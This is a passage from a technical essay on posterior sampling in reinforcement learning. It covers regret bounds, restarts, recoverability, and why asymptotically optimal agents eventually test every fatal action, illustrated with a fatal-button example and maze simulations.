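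Here $r$ and $P$ are the expected reward and the transition probabilities at $(s_h,a_h)$, and $V_{k,h+1}(s')$ is the agent's expected reward from $s'$ onwards if $M_k$ is true. An error about a state the agent never visits adds nothing to the regret, and each visit to a state provides data about it.

We can check this by adding restarts to the button example. The agent may now press at the first step of every episode, and the rewards per step are unchanged. In each episode until the first press, the button is fatal and PSRL draws "good" with probability $p(1-p)$, and the button is good and PSRL draws "fatal" with the same probability. The agent loses $H/2$ in either case, by pressing a fatal button or leaving a good one alone, so the expected regret in that episode is $p(1-p)H$. The disappointment is also $p(1-p)H$, because the agent expects $H$ from a fatal button and gets 0, and it is never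 disappointed when it takes the safe action.

The agent has still not pressed after $k-1$ episodes with probability $p^{k-1}$, and its first press settles the matter. The regret over all episodes is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{k-1}\,p(1-p)H=pH.$$

The agent's expected total loss is less than the reward of one good episode, however long it runs. It will still eventually press a fatal button, but only once.

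The identity holds only if the prior matches the process that produced $M^*$. If the agent gives the fatal hypotheses too little probability, it samples them too rarely, and the two optimal values no longer cancel.

### The bounds since 2013

In more general MDPs, the agent has to learn about many states and actions from noisy data. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $K$ the number of episodes and $T=HK$ the total number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, an estimate from observed frequencies is typically off by about $1/\sqrt n$. The next state can change the rest of the episode's reward by at most $H$, so this error adds about $H/\sqrt n$ to the regret. Over $n$ visits, the $1/\sqrt n$ terms add up to about $2\sqrt n$. The total over all $SA$ pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, at about $2\sqrt{SAT}$.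 This suggests a regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, or $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

The rough calculation ignores the fact that $P_{M_k}$ and $V_{k,h+1}$ come from the same draw, so an error in the transition probabilities can coincide with an error in the value of the states they lead to. Osband and colleagues handled this by bounding the error of the whole transition distribution at once, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ and gives a bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for any prior. Osband and Van Roy removed the extra factor, but only for priors that give the transition probabilities of each state-action pair their own independent Dirichlet distribution (a standard prior for a list of probabilities).

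Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction. For every prior and every number of episodes, they proved

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\;\le\; C\sqrt{SAH^3K}\cdot\log\text{ factors}\;+\;C\,S^2AH^2\cdot\log\text{ factors},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Their proof inserts the observed frequencies $\hat p$ between the sampled and the true probabilities. If $V_k$ is the optimal value function of the sampled MDP and $V^*$ that of the true one, the transition error becomes

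$$(P_{M_k}-\hat p)\,V_k+(\hat p-P_{M^*})\,V^*+(\hat p-P_{M^*})(V_k-V^*).$$

The first two terms pair each model with its own value function, which is fixed once the model is given, so ordinary statistics of averages apply. Only the last term needs a bound over the whole distribution, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. That term also contains $V_k-V^*$, which tends to shrink as the agent learns, so the extra factor stays out of the leading term.

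| Work | Prior | Transition rules within an episode | Leading term | Excess over the best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | any | constant | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy | independent Dirichlet | constant | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Goo and Hong | any | may change from step to step | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | none |

The minimax rate is the best guarantee that any algorithm can give for the hardest problem in a class, so it depends on the class. If the rules may change from step to step, the agent has $H$ times as many probabilities to learn, and no algorithm can guarantee better than $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. If the rules stay constant, the minimax rate is $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that PSRL achieves this rate, but the new theorem's bound is still worse by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

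Being able to use any prior matters if some states are dangerous. With an independent prior, an agent can learn that an action is fatal in a given state only by trying it there. With a joint prior, evidence from one place can change the agent's beliefs about another, just as tapping the ice at the edge of a frozen pond can tell a walker about the ice in the middle. The theorem therefore covers agents that could learn of a danger from a safe distance, although PSRL does not deliberately seek such evidence.

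All three bounds apply to regret averaged over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the average can be low even if the algorithm learns poorly in individual environments. Because regret is never negative, the regret in an environment with prior probability $w$ is at most the Bayesian bound divided by $w$. If the only environment with a trap has prior probability 1/1000, the bound on its regret is a thousand times the Bayesian bound.

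### Why sampling learns faster than optimism

Osband and Van Roy give good reasons to prefer sampling to optimism. The usual regret proof for an optimistic algorithm constructs a confidence set that contains $M^*$ with high probability, has the agent act on the best MDP in the set, and bounds how far the agent's reward falls short of what that MDP predicts. They show that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound, because the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one and so also lies in the set with high probability. The set is used only in the proof, so PSRL can run without constructing it.

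Their main complaint is that practical optimistic algorithms are far too optimistic. UCRL2, a standard example, computes a separate range for the reward and the transition probabilities of each state-action pair, then assumes the most favorable value in every range at once. Suppose an agent moves at random to one of 100 states and has estimated the reward in each with an independent error of about 0.1. The errors largely cancel in the average, which is off by only about 0.01. An optimistic algorithm that raises all 100 estimates by 0.1 overrates the average by 0.1, ten times as much. This ratio grows like $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states, and something similar happens over the steps of an episode. A better-shaped confidence set would leave out these extreme combinations, but finding the best policy over such a set can be NP-hard even in simple bandits, whereas PSRL has to solve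 only the one MDP it has drawn.

They tested this on chains of $N$ states, in which the agent had $N$ steps per episode and could earn a positive expected reward only by moving right at every step. The number of episodes needed to reduce average regret to 0.1 grew roughly as $N^5$ for UCRL2 and $N^3$ for PSRL. Tripling the chain's length therefore multiplies the learning time by about 243 for UCRL2 and 27 for PSRL. PSRL found the best policy in every run on chains of up to 100 states.

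This is an argument about statistical efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from each episode, and safety doesn't come into it. A trip to the far end of the chain that turns out to be worthless costs one episode. An algorithm that is good at getting there quickly would be just as good at reaching a trap there. PSRL's draws are less extreme than UCRL2's combinations of best cases, so it probably makes fewer pointless trips to unfamiliar states, and some of those states may be dangerous. But that is a side effect, and in the button problem, which has just one uncertain fact, it vanishes. (The vocabulary can mislead here. Osband and colleagues call UCRL2's confidence sets too conservative, which in statistics means that they are wider than necessary. A wider set makes an optimist bolder.)

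### What a restart is worth

Restarts help in the proofs as they helped Kosoy's agent, by limiting how much reward the agent can lose through a mistake and letting it use what it learned. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of an episode can't exceed $H$, even if the agent falls into a trap at the first step.

Restarting a simulator takes almost no effort, but restarting a physical robot requires someone to carry it back or buy a new one. Regret doesn't include this effort or expense unless the designer includes it in the rewards. If a disaster gives a reward of $-L$ per step instead of 0, the range of rewards grows from 1 to $1+L$, and the regret bounds grow by the same factor.

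We can make restarts rarer by lengthening the episodes while keeping the total number of steps fixed. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, the leading term $H\sqrt{SAT}$ is about 63,000 for episodes of 10 steps, or 6% of the maximum possible reward. It is about 632,000 for episodes of 100 steps, and it passes a million at about 158 steps. A bound above a million is uninformative, since no agent can lose more than that. The second term in Goo and Hong's theorem reaches a million at only 50 steps. With one episode of a million steps, the leading term is more than 6,000 times the largest possible loss.

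The failure comes from PSRL itself and not just from a weakness in the proof, since its regret in the button example with a single episode is $p(1-p)T$, which grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime. Redrawing a hypothesis partway through without a restart would only delay the press, as the previous section showed.

Recent work has extended PSRL to richer environments but still relies on restarts. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) study systems whose states are vectors of real numbers with no upper limit, as in robotics. They prove a Bayesian regret of order $H\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, where $\gamma_T$ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the information the agent expects to gain about the system in $T$ steps. They also show that the visited states very probably stay inside a ball whose radius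 grows only logarithmically with time. However, every episode starts from a fresh state near the origin, and the result does not rule out a trap inside the ball.

### Assumptions that replace restarts

Without episodes, an analysis needs another reason to expect the agent to return to earlier states. A common choice is to assume a finite diameter $D$, which is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Osband and colleagues give UCRL2's regret without episodes as $DS\sqrt{AT}$. If leaving some state takes 10,000 steps, $D$ is at least 10,000 and the bound grows in proportion. If the agent can never leave, $D$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

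Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent draw a new hypothesis each time it returns to its starting state. They assume that this state is recurrent in the true MDP under every policy that is optimal for some hypothesis in the prior, so the agent returns there with probability 1 however wrong the hypothesis it draws. Their example is a server that can work fast or slowly, with packets arriving at an unknown rate. If the queue has limited room, it will eventually be empty again even if the server works too slowly, and the agent learns something about the rate from every arrival.

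Under this and some further assumptions, they show that, with high probability, the number of steps with a suboptimal action grows only logarithmically with time. This result is stronger than a bound that holds only on average over the prior, in that it holds for a fixed environment, provided that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses close to the truth.

The button violates the recurrence assumption. Pressing is optimal under the good hypothesis, and if the button is fatal, an agent that presses never returns. Still, the assumption doesn't forbid traps altogether. A world may contain a cliff as long as no hypothesis in the prior recommends walking over it. The designer then has to know enough about the cliff to leave out every hypothesis that would lead the agent there, and the theorem takes this knowledge for granted. (An agent may also get it from outside, as in a variant of posterior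 sampling that consults an adviser.)

*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) lists similar conditions assumed in other analyses without episodes, such as ergodicity and a finite diameter. Its own theorem assumes that every transition has a positive probability density under every hypothesis, which also excludes regions that an agent can enter but not leave. Unlike most work on the subject, the paper also examines what happens when this assumption fails.

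### Two doors

Their example is close to Kosoy's two-state trap. The agent must go through door A or door B at the first step, and it can never come back. It receives a reward of 1 at every step behind the right door and 0 behind the wrong one. The two hypotheses are "A is right" and "B is right".

Suppose that the prior gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Thompson sampling goes through A with probability 0.9 and through B with probability 0.1. It therefore chooses correctly with probability

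$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

The Bayes-optimal policy always goes through door A and is right with probability 0.90. An optimistic agent rates the doors equally, since each hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 forever behind its own door. If the agent breaks the tie with a coin flip, it is right half the time.

Each wrong choice adds 1 to the regret at every step from then on. After a thousand steps behind the doors, the average regret is 100 for the Bayes-optimal policy, 180 for Thompson sampling and 500 for the coin-tossing optimist. All three grow in proportion to time, and no rule can average less than 100, because nothing the agent can observe before choosing adds information to the prior.

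If B is right, Thompson sampling chooses correctly 10% of the time, while the Bayes-optimal agent never does. But B has only a 10% chance of being right, and when it is wrong, Thompson sampling chooses incorrectly 10% of the time.

### Regret that forgives permanent losses

Adelman and colleagues use this example to split regret into three parts. Pick a step $n$, let $X_n$ be the state that the agent has reached by then, and let $X_n^*$ be the state that the best policy would have reached. Write $V^*(x)$ for the best value available from $x$ in the true environment, and $V^\pi_n$ for the expected return of the agent's own rule $\pi$ from step $n$ on. Then

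$$\mathrm{Reg}=\text{loss before } n+\gamma^n\Big[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}V^*(X_n^*)-\mathbb{E}V^*(X_n)}_{\text{state regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}V^*(X_n)-V^\pi_n}_{\text{residual regret}}\Big].$$

State regret is the future reward the agent has lost by ending up in a worse state, even if it acts perfectly from now on. Residual regret is the further reward it will lose by acting imperfectly from its current state.

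Their theorem states that the expected residual regret under Thompson sampling goes to zero exponentially fast. Besides positive densities, it assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses and that every action in every state provides evidence that distinguishes any two of them. The agent therefore learns the truth whatever it does. In one of their simulations, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with noisy rewards. The average rewards of the first and second actions are 0.3 and 0.8 under the true hypothesis, and 0.5 and 0.4 under the false one. The agent starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. It needs about 40 steps to learn which one is true, and its residual regret falls to zero as it becomes certain. No choice has lasting consequences in this simulation, so residual regret is a good measure of how well the agent has learned.

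The two-door example violates the theorem's assumptions, but residual regret still disappears, for a different reason. Every action behind the wrong door gives a reward of 0, so the agent can make no further mistakes. After the first step, residual regret is exactly zero for Thompson sampling, for the Bayes-optimal policy and for an agent that chose the wrong door on purpose. In another example from the paper, the wrong room still offers a choice between 0 and 0.5 per step. A Thompson sampler quickly learns that it should have gone to the other room, where it could have had 1 per step, and takes 0.5 from then on. It has no residual regret, but a state regret of 0.5 per step.

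The same effect appears gradually with the fatal button. Suppose that $p=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent redraws at every step, and the button is in fact fatal. The two parts then develop as follows, in the average units of the previous section.

| Steps taken | Probability of being dead | State regret | Residual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.251 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.317 | 0.092 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.002 |

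The agent learns nothing while it is alive, and its policy doesn't improve. Its residual regret falls only because the agent is increasingly likely to be dead. An optimistic agent, which presses at once, has zero residual regret from the second step on.

Adelman and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that at step $n$ the agent can't change the past or its current state. It can still control only residual regret, so they argue that this is the right measure for deciding whether to continue Thompson sampling. That is sound advice for an agent that is already behind a door. But whoever picks the agent's rule picks it before the first step, when all three parts are still undecided, so a comparison of rules for safety has to include all three.

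Requiring residual regret to vanish under both hypotheses can even make an agent less safe. At $p=0.99$ the Bayes-optimal agent never presses the button, so if the button is good, the agent's residual regret stays at 0.5 forever and it fails the criterion. To meet the criterion, an agent must eventually press a good button with probability 1. Good and fatal buttons look the same until they are pressed, so in this problem any agent that meets the criterion is certain to press the button and die if it is fatal. The criterion is closely related to asymptotic optimality, which Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling in a far larger class of environments.

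## Thompson sampling when any computable environment is possible

The theorems for MDPs need restarts or some other assumption that brings the agent back. Leike and colleagues drop these assumptions. Their agent never restarts, and its environment may depend on the whole history, have hidden states and contain traps. They require only that the class of hypotheses $\mathcal M$ contains the true environment $\mu$ and is countable, so that every hypothesis can have a positive prior probability. The class of all computable environments is countable. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. One example is a world where a door opens only at prime-numbered steps.

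### The algorithm and its guarantee

The rule is the usual one, except that it now fixes how long the agent keeps each draw:

$$\rho \sim w(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \text{then follow } \pi^*_\rho \text{ for } H_t(\varepsilon_t) \text{ steps.}$$

Here $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon, the number of steps until less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. The tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the agent keeps later draws for longer. At $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 459 steps for a tolerance of 1% and 917 steps for 0.01%. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents such algorithms as models of rational behavior, not for practical use.

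Call $V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the agent's shortfall at step $t$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in the class, the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_t)\big]\to 0 .$$

This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean. It sets no rate of convergence, so the agent may waste its first trillion steps and still satisfy it. Two other versions of the property matter below.

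| Version | What must go to zero | An agent that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the shortfall itself, with probability 1 | Inq |
| In mean | the expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | the shortfall averaged over all steps so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp |

BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy unless it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. It then follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

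Thompson sampling does not achieve the strong version because it never stops making some mistakes. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.5 per step at home, or walk two steps to a passage that gives no reward while it is shut. Under one hypothesis the passage never opens, and under the others it opens after step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on. A wasted trip rules out every hypothesis under which the passage would already be open, but not those under which it opens later, so the agent will eventually go again. Halfway there it would do better to turn back, but it keeps following the hypothesis it sampled. At $\gamma=0.99$ its shortfall at that point is about 0.005. The trips become rare enough to satisfy the theorem, but they continue forever.

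### How the proof works

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an informal argument that sorts the hypotheses into three groups. If the agent draws a hypothesis whose best policy is also nearly best in the true environment, it acts well. If it draws one that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight. A hypothesis that predicts too little reward may keep its weight when drawn, since its predictions may be correct along the policy it recommends. But whenever the agent draws a good hypothesis instead, the rewards are higher than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted, and the pessimistic hypothesis loses weight.

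With random rewards, bad luck can look like a refutation, so the actual proof takes a different route.

The posterior weights converge, and the weight of the true environment stays above zero. Eventually, a finite set of hypotheses holds nearly all the weight, and each of them has weight at least $w_{\min}>0$.

A Bayesian agent also learns to predict the results of its own behavior. The surviving hypotheses' predictions therefore become accurate about what will happen when the agent follows its actual rule, including its random draws.

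Under that rule, every surviving hypothesis has a chance of being sampled. The agent may redraw once within the period that matters, so it follows a given survivor's best policy throughout with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. If the truth and a sampled hypothesis $\rho$ differ by $d$ on the results of that policy, they differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ on the results of the agent's own behavior. For example, if $w_{\min}$ is 0.1 and the difference for the agent's own behavior has fallen below 0.0001, $d$ must be below 0.01.

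So $\rho$ is nearly right about its own best policy and about the truly best one, which gives

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy for $\rho$. Following $\pi^*_\rho$ in the true environment is therefore almost as good as following the true environment's best policy.

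In the fatal-button problem, the two hypotheses predict different results as long as the agent might still press the button. The second step of the proof requires this disagreement to vanish, which happens only if the agent presses the button. The proof works for this problem because the agent takes that risk.

A dead agent has no shortfall, just as it had no residual regret in the previous section. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that the agent even has to explore all of them because they "might contain hidden treasure". They also see a tension between a guarantee that covers only the distant future and an agent that discounts that future. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, but think these are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

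### Recoverability

To bound regret, which does not forgive traps, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big| \to 0 .$$

In a recoverable environment, if the worst possible policy runs until step $t$ and the best policy then takes over, the loss compared with having followed the best policy all along shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In the previous section's terms, the state regret of every policy must vanish. The environment with the fatal button is not recoverable, because after a press the best policy can get only 0 instead of 0.5, however much time has passed.

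In a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step goes to zero. Such an agent eventually acts almost as well, in expectation, as it could from its current position, and recoverability rules out lasting losses from earlier mistakes, such as the 0.5 per step that follows a fatal press.

With a constant discount factor, the condition excludes much more than traps. Suppose a bad policy can leave the agent ten steps away from the only source of reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses 9.6% of the value by walking back, and this loss is the same after a million steps as at the start, so the environment isn't recoverable. The effective horizon has to grow so that a ten-step walk loses a shrinking share of the value. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting the reward at step $t$ by $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The horizon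 for a 1% tolerance is then about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000. The horizon must also grow more slowly than time, or the agent could keep devoting a fixed share of its life to exploration.

Even an agent that knows the true environment can have linear regret if the environment is not recoverable. Suppose one choice pays 1 per step for fifty steps and then 0 forever, and the other pays 0.9 forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, their normalized discounted values are 0.995 and 0.9, so a fully informed agent chooses the first. Regret sums rewards without discounting, so it grows by 0.9 per step after the first fifty steps.

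### A loss without any trap

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even in a recoverable environment. In the earlier bandit with a nearly perfect arm, whose reward is $1-\varepsilon$, Thompson sampling loses about $n/2$ over $n$ steps while it searches the $n$ other arms, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy loses only $\varepsilon n$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and at least three candidate arms, the Bayes-optimal agent never looks for the better arm if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0099.

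The $n/2$ figure assumes that the agent drops an arm after one failure. The algorithm in the theorem keeps each draw for a whole effective horizon, so it keeps pulling an arm even after that arm has failed. With 100 candidate arms and a horizon of 459 steps, it pulls worthless arms for an average of nearly 23,000 steps. The table gives the expected discounted value for $\varepsilon=0.001$.

| Rule | Value at $\gamma=0.99$ |
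|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 0.999 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw after every pull | 0.634 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw every 459 steps | 0.010 |

Regret in the long run gives the opposite ranking. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.001 at every step forever, whereas a Thompson sampler loses nothing once it has found the best arm. If it redraws after every pull, its total loss of about 50 is the smaller one from about step 50,000 onwards. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ hardly cares about anything so distant. (A designer can bring the two rules close together by putting the mixture itself among the hypotheses with a high prior probability.)

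### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues turned the remark about exploring every trap into a theorem. They define an event as any set of complete histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for every event. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

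An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if a recognizable kind of situation keeps coming up in which the agent could bring $E$ about. More exactly, there must be

- a decidable context $\tau$, meaning a set of histories that a program can recognize, which occurs infinitely often,
- a computable policy $\pi^E$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$, such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ makes $E$ happen with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

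If no such combination exists, $E$ has become inaccessible. For a fatal button that nobody has pressed, $\tau$ is any step at which the button is still there, $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.

The theorem also needs what they call the No Heaven assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the true environment the agent's value must not approach 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_t) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

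The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step forever, because it could then have no reason to look for anything better.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent's destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated.

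The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it presses a certain button three times, survives, and never presses it again. Consider another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth press, then pays the maximum reward from then on. This environment is computable, and the agent never sees anything that distinguishes it from the true one. There, the agent could achieve a value of 1 at any moment by pressing the button again, but under the No Heaven assumption its value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. So it is not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the premise. The same argument works for any number of presses, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to courses of action of any length. The agent must therefore repeat every such course of action infinitely often, from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

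Each repetition of $\pi^E$ makes $E$ happen with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the chance of avoiding $E$ through $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

A slightly weaker result holds for weak asymptotic optimality. It requires the context $\tau$ to occur on a share of all steps that stays above zero. The result doesn't cover a danger that the agent meets only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the share of such steps tends to zero and a weakly optimal agent may act badly on them.

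"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If somebody locks the poison cupboard for good, poisoning becomes inaccessible, but few people would call the agent incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which cannot destroy itself. They argue that a capable agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that losing all of them would mean losing most of its abilities. A psychiatric patient, for example, can do harm even with a pen. Still, an agent could count as "incapacitated" because a designer removed the hazards in time, even though the agent did nothing to bring this about.

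### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues apply the weak version of the theorem to Thompson sampling, citing Leike and colleagues for the claim that it is weakly asymptotically optimal. But Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Neither property implies the other, so the theorem does not directly apply. Cohen and colleagues also write, however, that Thompson sampling tries everything in the required sense, even without the No Heaven assumption, and we can see why in the case of a single fatal action.

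The hypothesis that the fourth press opens paradise makes the same predictions as the truth until the fourth press, so the ratio of their posterior weights doesn't change before then. The weight of the truth doesn't go to zero, so the weight of the paradise hypothesis doesn't either. The agent therefore has at least some fixed positive chance of pressing at every draw, and it eventually does, as in the fatal-button problem.

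This may take a very long time. A strange hypothesis may have a posterior weight of one in $2^{40}$. If pressing were optimal only under that hypothesis, the agent would need about a trillion draws before it pressed, or some $5\times10^{14}$ steps at 459 steps per draw. But the weights of all hypotheses under which pressing is optimal add up, so the wait may be far shorter. As with the button at $p=0.99$, a death this late has almost no effect on the discounted value.

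The theorem mostly doesn't apply to optimistic agents, because Sunehag and Hutter prove them asymptotically optimal only for finite or compact classes of hypotheses, and the argument about paradise needs all computable environments. In a finite class, an optimistic agent can stop exploring if the evidence never refutes its favorite hypothesis. It then receives the reward that hypothesis predicts, which is at least as much as the true environment could offer from there.

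For deterministic environments, there is also a bound on the number of steps on which the optimist's expected return is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best still available. With ten hypotheses, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ set to 1% of the largest possible return, there are at most about 4,600 such steps. This bound, too, ignores return that a trap has already put out of reach.

When the hypotheses include all computable environments, an optimistic agent rates every action equally, because for each action some hypothesis not yet ruled out predicts the maximum reward forever afterward.

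### Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how a Bayes-optimal agent behaves instead. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 forever. The agent gives "forever" a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps:

$$w(\nu_i)=\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}, \qquad i=0,1,2,\dots$$

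Let $\gamma=0.9$. At the first step, action 1 works with probability 0.25. Trying it once and going back to action 0 after a failure has value 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores at first.

Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never work is now 102/103, or about 99%. Even if we assume that in the remaining 1% of cases the agent would receive the full reward at once, another try is worth at most

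$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1 = 0.455 .$$

This is less than 0.5 and stays below it at every later step, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to work at step 200, the agent keeps earning 0.5 per step when it could earn 1.

Orseau proved in 2010 that this happens to every Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses include all computable environments, whatever its prior. In Leike's explanation of the proof, the familiar action gives a reward of 0.5, and every exploratory trip lasts so long that an agent setting out on it has a value close to zero. A Bayesian agent learns the true value of its own policy, so if it kept making such trips forever, its expected value at the start of a trip would approach zero. But the true environment keeps a posterior weight of at least $w(\mu)$, and in that environment the agent can get 0.5 by staying where it is. Its expected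 value therefore never falls below $w(\mu)/2$, and the trips must eventually stop. If another environment looks the same up to that point but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for exploring, the agent never discovers this reward there, and its shortfall stays at 0.5 forever. Orseau called this the good enough effect.

Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes asymptotically optimal in finite ergodic MDPs if its effective horizon grows without limit. No mistake is permanent in these environments, and the agent can explore everything in a fixed number of steps, which take up an ever smaller part of its horizon. But a class that contains all computable environments also contains traps. Leike, using a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that an agent in such a class either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

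Leike still considers asymptotic optimality the only objective and nontrivial criterion for general environments. Bayes optimality depends on the prior, and an agent with a bad prior can be Bayes-optimal and still behave absurdly. Cohen and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They find it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they want researchers on safe exploration to look for a goal other than asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

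On safety, Cohen and colleagues have the better argument. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually test every claim of hidden reward, however improbable, and it can't undo a fatal test. The Bayes-optimal policy's dependence on its prior is a real weakness, but a Thompson sampler also depends on its prior, which affects how soon it dies.

### What the simulations found

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested such agents on small problems. The software is named after AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, but the agents tested considered a far smaller class. They moved through a maze of 10 × 10 tiles without traps, in which one tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step and every move carried a penalty of 1. Each hypothesis placed the reward tile in a different location, and all had the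 same prior probability. Each agent had 50 runs, usually of 200 steps.

Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayes agent and did not find the reward tile before step 50 in any of its 50 runs. Aslanides gives two reasons. First, the agent walks to the sampled tile and stays there until the next draw, about ten to fifteen steps later. Four steps are enough to rule a tile out, because the probability that the reward tile gives no reward four times in a row is only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. This is the overcommitment we saw in the bandit with the nearly perfect arm. Second, the planner looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so when the draw placed the reward further away, the agent could not see it and did nothing useful. A longer horizon would help with the second problem but make the first one worse.

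Planning took less computation for Thompson sampling by a factor equal to the number of hypotheses, about a hundred in this maze, so it could have searched more thoroughly with the same amount of computation. Thompson sampling also did much better than Q-learning, a standard method that explored here by making occasional random moves. Q-learning's average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

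The Bayes agent in these tests was only an approximation. Two other agents that ignored reward and sought improbable observations collected more reward than it did, because the tile that gave reward was also the only source of noise. This is puzzling because an exact Bayes-optimal agent with the same hypotheses and prior should do at least as well on average as any other agent. Aslanides considered a weak planner or a programming error as explanations, but thought both implausible and left the question open. The exact size of the gap between the Bayes agent and Thompson sampling therefore means little, although the reasons for Thompson sampling's slow start don't depend on it.

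Cohen and colleagues later used the same software with traps. Each tile was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step afterward. A good tile gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, did better than all three. It leaves exploration to a mentor who knows where the traps are.

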